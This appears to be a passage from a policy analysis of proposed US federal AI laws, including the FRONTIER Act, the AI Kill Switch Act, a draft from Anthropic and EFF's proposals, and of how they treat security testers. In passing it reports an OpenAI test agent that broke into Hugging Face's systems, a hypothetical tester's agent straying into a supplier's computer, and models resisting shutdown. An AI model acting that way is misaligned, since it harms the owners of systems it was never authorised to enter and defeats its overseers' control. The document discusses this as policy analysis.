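A federal law could replace several of the state definitions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with colleagues on 23 July, would forbid states to impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets. Connecticut's section on whistleblowers seems to fall outside these areas. The bill might therefore replace the state definitions that give companies a reason to filter with a federal one, but leave in place Connecticut's definition, which includes authorisation but is in a law that doesn't lead to filters.

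The federal definition has two cyber clauses. One is close to California's and leaves "cyberattack" undefined. The other is new and covers a model that provides help with a "cyber weapon" if that help "is not publicly available". The FRONTIER Act's definitions don't explain the term "cyber weapon". California's similar clause for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requires expert-level assistance and doesn't mention cyber weapons.

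Suppose the hospital's tester finds an unpublished flaw in server software and asks a model for an exploit to prove it. No public source contains the exploit, so the model's help can't count as publicly available. It is much less clear whether the exploit is a weapon, because the tester uses it to open one server, but the same code would work against every hospital that runs the software. It makes no difference that a person is in charge or that the hospital agreed. The bill does require a foreseeable risk of harm on the same scale as California's law, but for testers this clause is still a step back towards the word "assist", which California removed in 2025.

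Another definition in the bill could help security researchers. The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate, and the bill calls precautions adequate if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could count the flaws that defenders find and repair among the benefits. None of the state laws on cyber triggers contains such a balancing test. The definition would not oblige a developer to serve any particular tester, but a company that relaxed a filter could defend the decision with figures for both the benefits and the risk.

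The bill would also require developers to report a loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. If the tester's agent strayed from the hospital's systems to the supplier's computer, its developer might have to tell the Commerce Department. The text doesn't specify whether control is lost when an agent disobeys its user, its developer or either.

An earlier draft offered defenders more concrete help. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would have required AI companies to give developers of critical open-source software access to models that find and fix flaws. The bill as introduced has no such section, but it does require the Commerce Department to write minimum standards for safety frameworks within 180 days, after inviting public comments. Researchers could then submit comments, as they did in 2015, and have a second chance to ask for a definition. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the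 bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced a second bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on the same day. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order emergency measures, such as a shutdown, when a model caused certain kinds of incident. According to The Next Web, these include a model resisting being shut down, killing at least ten people or causing $100 million of damage. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" would not count, and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that this would seem to exclude a repeat of the break-in at Hugging Face. That break-in happened while OpenAI was running a structured test that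 Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of.

Connecticut's wording avoids this error. An exemption for testing would excuse OpenAI's agent because it depends on what the person who started the test was doing. An exemption for authorised access would not, because it depends on whether the owner of the affected computer had agreed. The testing exemption might also cover a penetration test, since security firms use "red-teaming" for staged attacks on a client. But testers would be unwise to defend it on that ground, because a rule that let a developer's agent break into strangers' systems would not last long after the next incident.

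Anthropic has been promoting its own draft. Politico obtained the confidential text. According to BagheeraAltered's summary, the government could block a model's release only if the model posed an imminent risk of harm on that same scale, through bioweapons, loss of control or cyberattack. A federal judge, not an agency, would have the power to halt the model. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models without needing a judge, and Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. Under the draft, the company could at least argue in court about what "cyberattack" means before defenders lost a tool. Anthropic would benefit from the draft more than most, since the June order was directed at its models.

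### EFF's alternative

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) advises legislators to concentrate on the "immediate, demonstrated risks" from the tests that went wrong that summer. It argues that OpenAI could have prevented or limited the break-in at Hugging Face with long-established security practices, such as better monitoring and stronger *sandboxing* (running a program where it can't reach anything outside). It says new law should fill gaps in existing law so that AI companies can't take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

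Such a rule would avoid the verification problem almost entirely, because the developer wouldn't have to guess what a stranger intends. A developer knows when it is running its own test and which systems it owns, and it can cut the test off from the rest of the internet. Such a law would give developers no new reason to refuse the hospital's tester, and it would have applied to the summer's incidents, all of which were far too small for the existing thresholds.

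It would not address the autumn's attacks. Outsiders carried those out using models that worked as intended, so sandboxing in a developer's laboratory would not have stopped them. A legislator mainly worried about criminals with AI agents will want a rule about what models do for their users, and that rule would again raise the question of permission.

EFF's approach might also apply to testers. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues write about companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, and a security firm that sends an agent into a hospital's network overnight is deploying one. A rule against careless tests could require the firm to confine the agent to the agreed machines and have someone monitor it. Most good firms would consider this normal practice, but the rule would place a duty on testers, which none of the ten state measures does.
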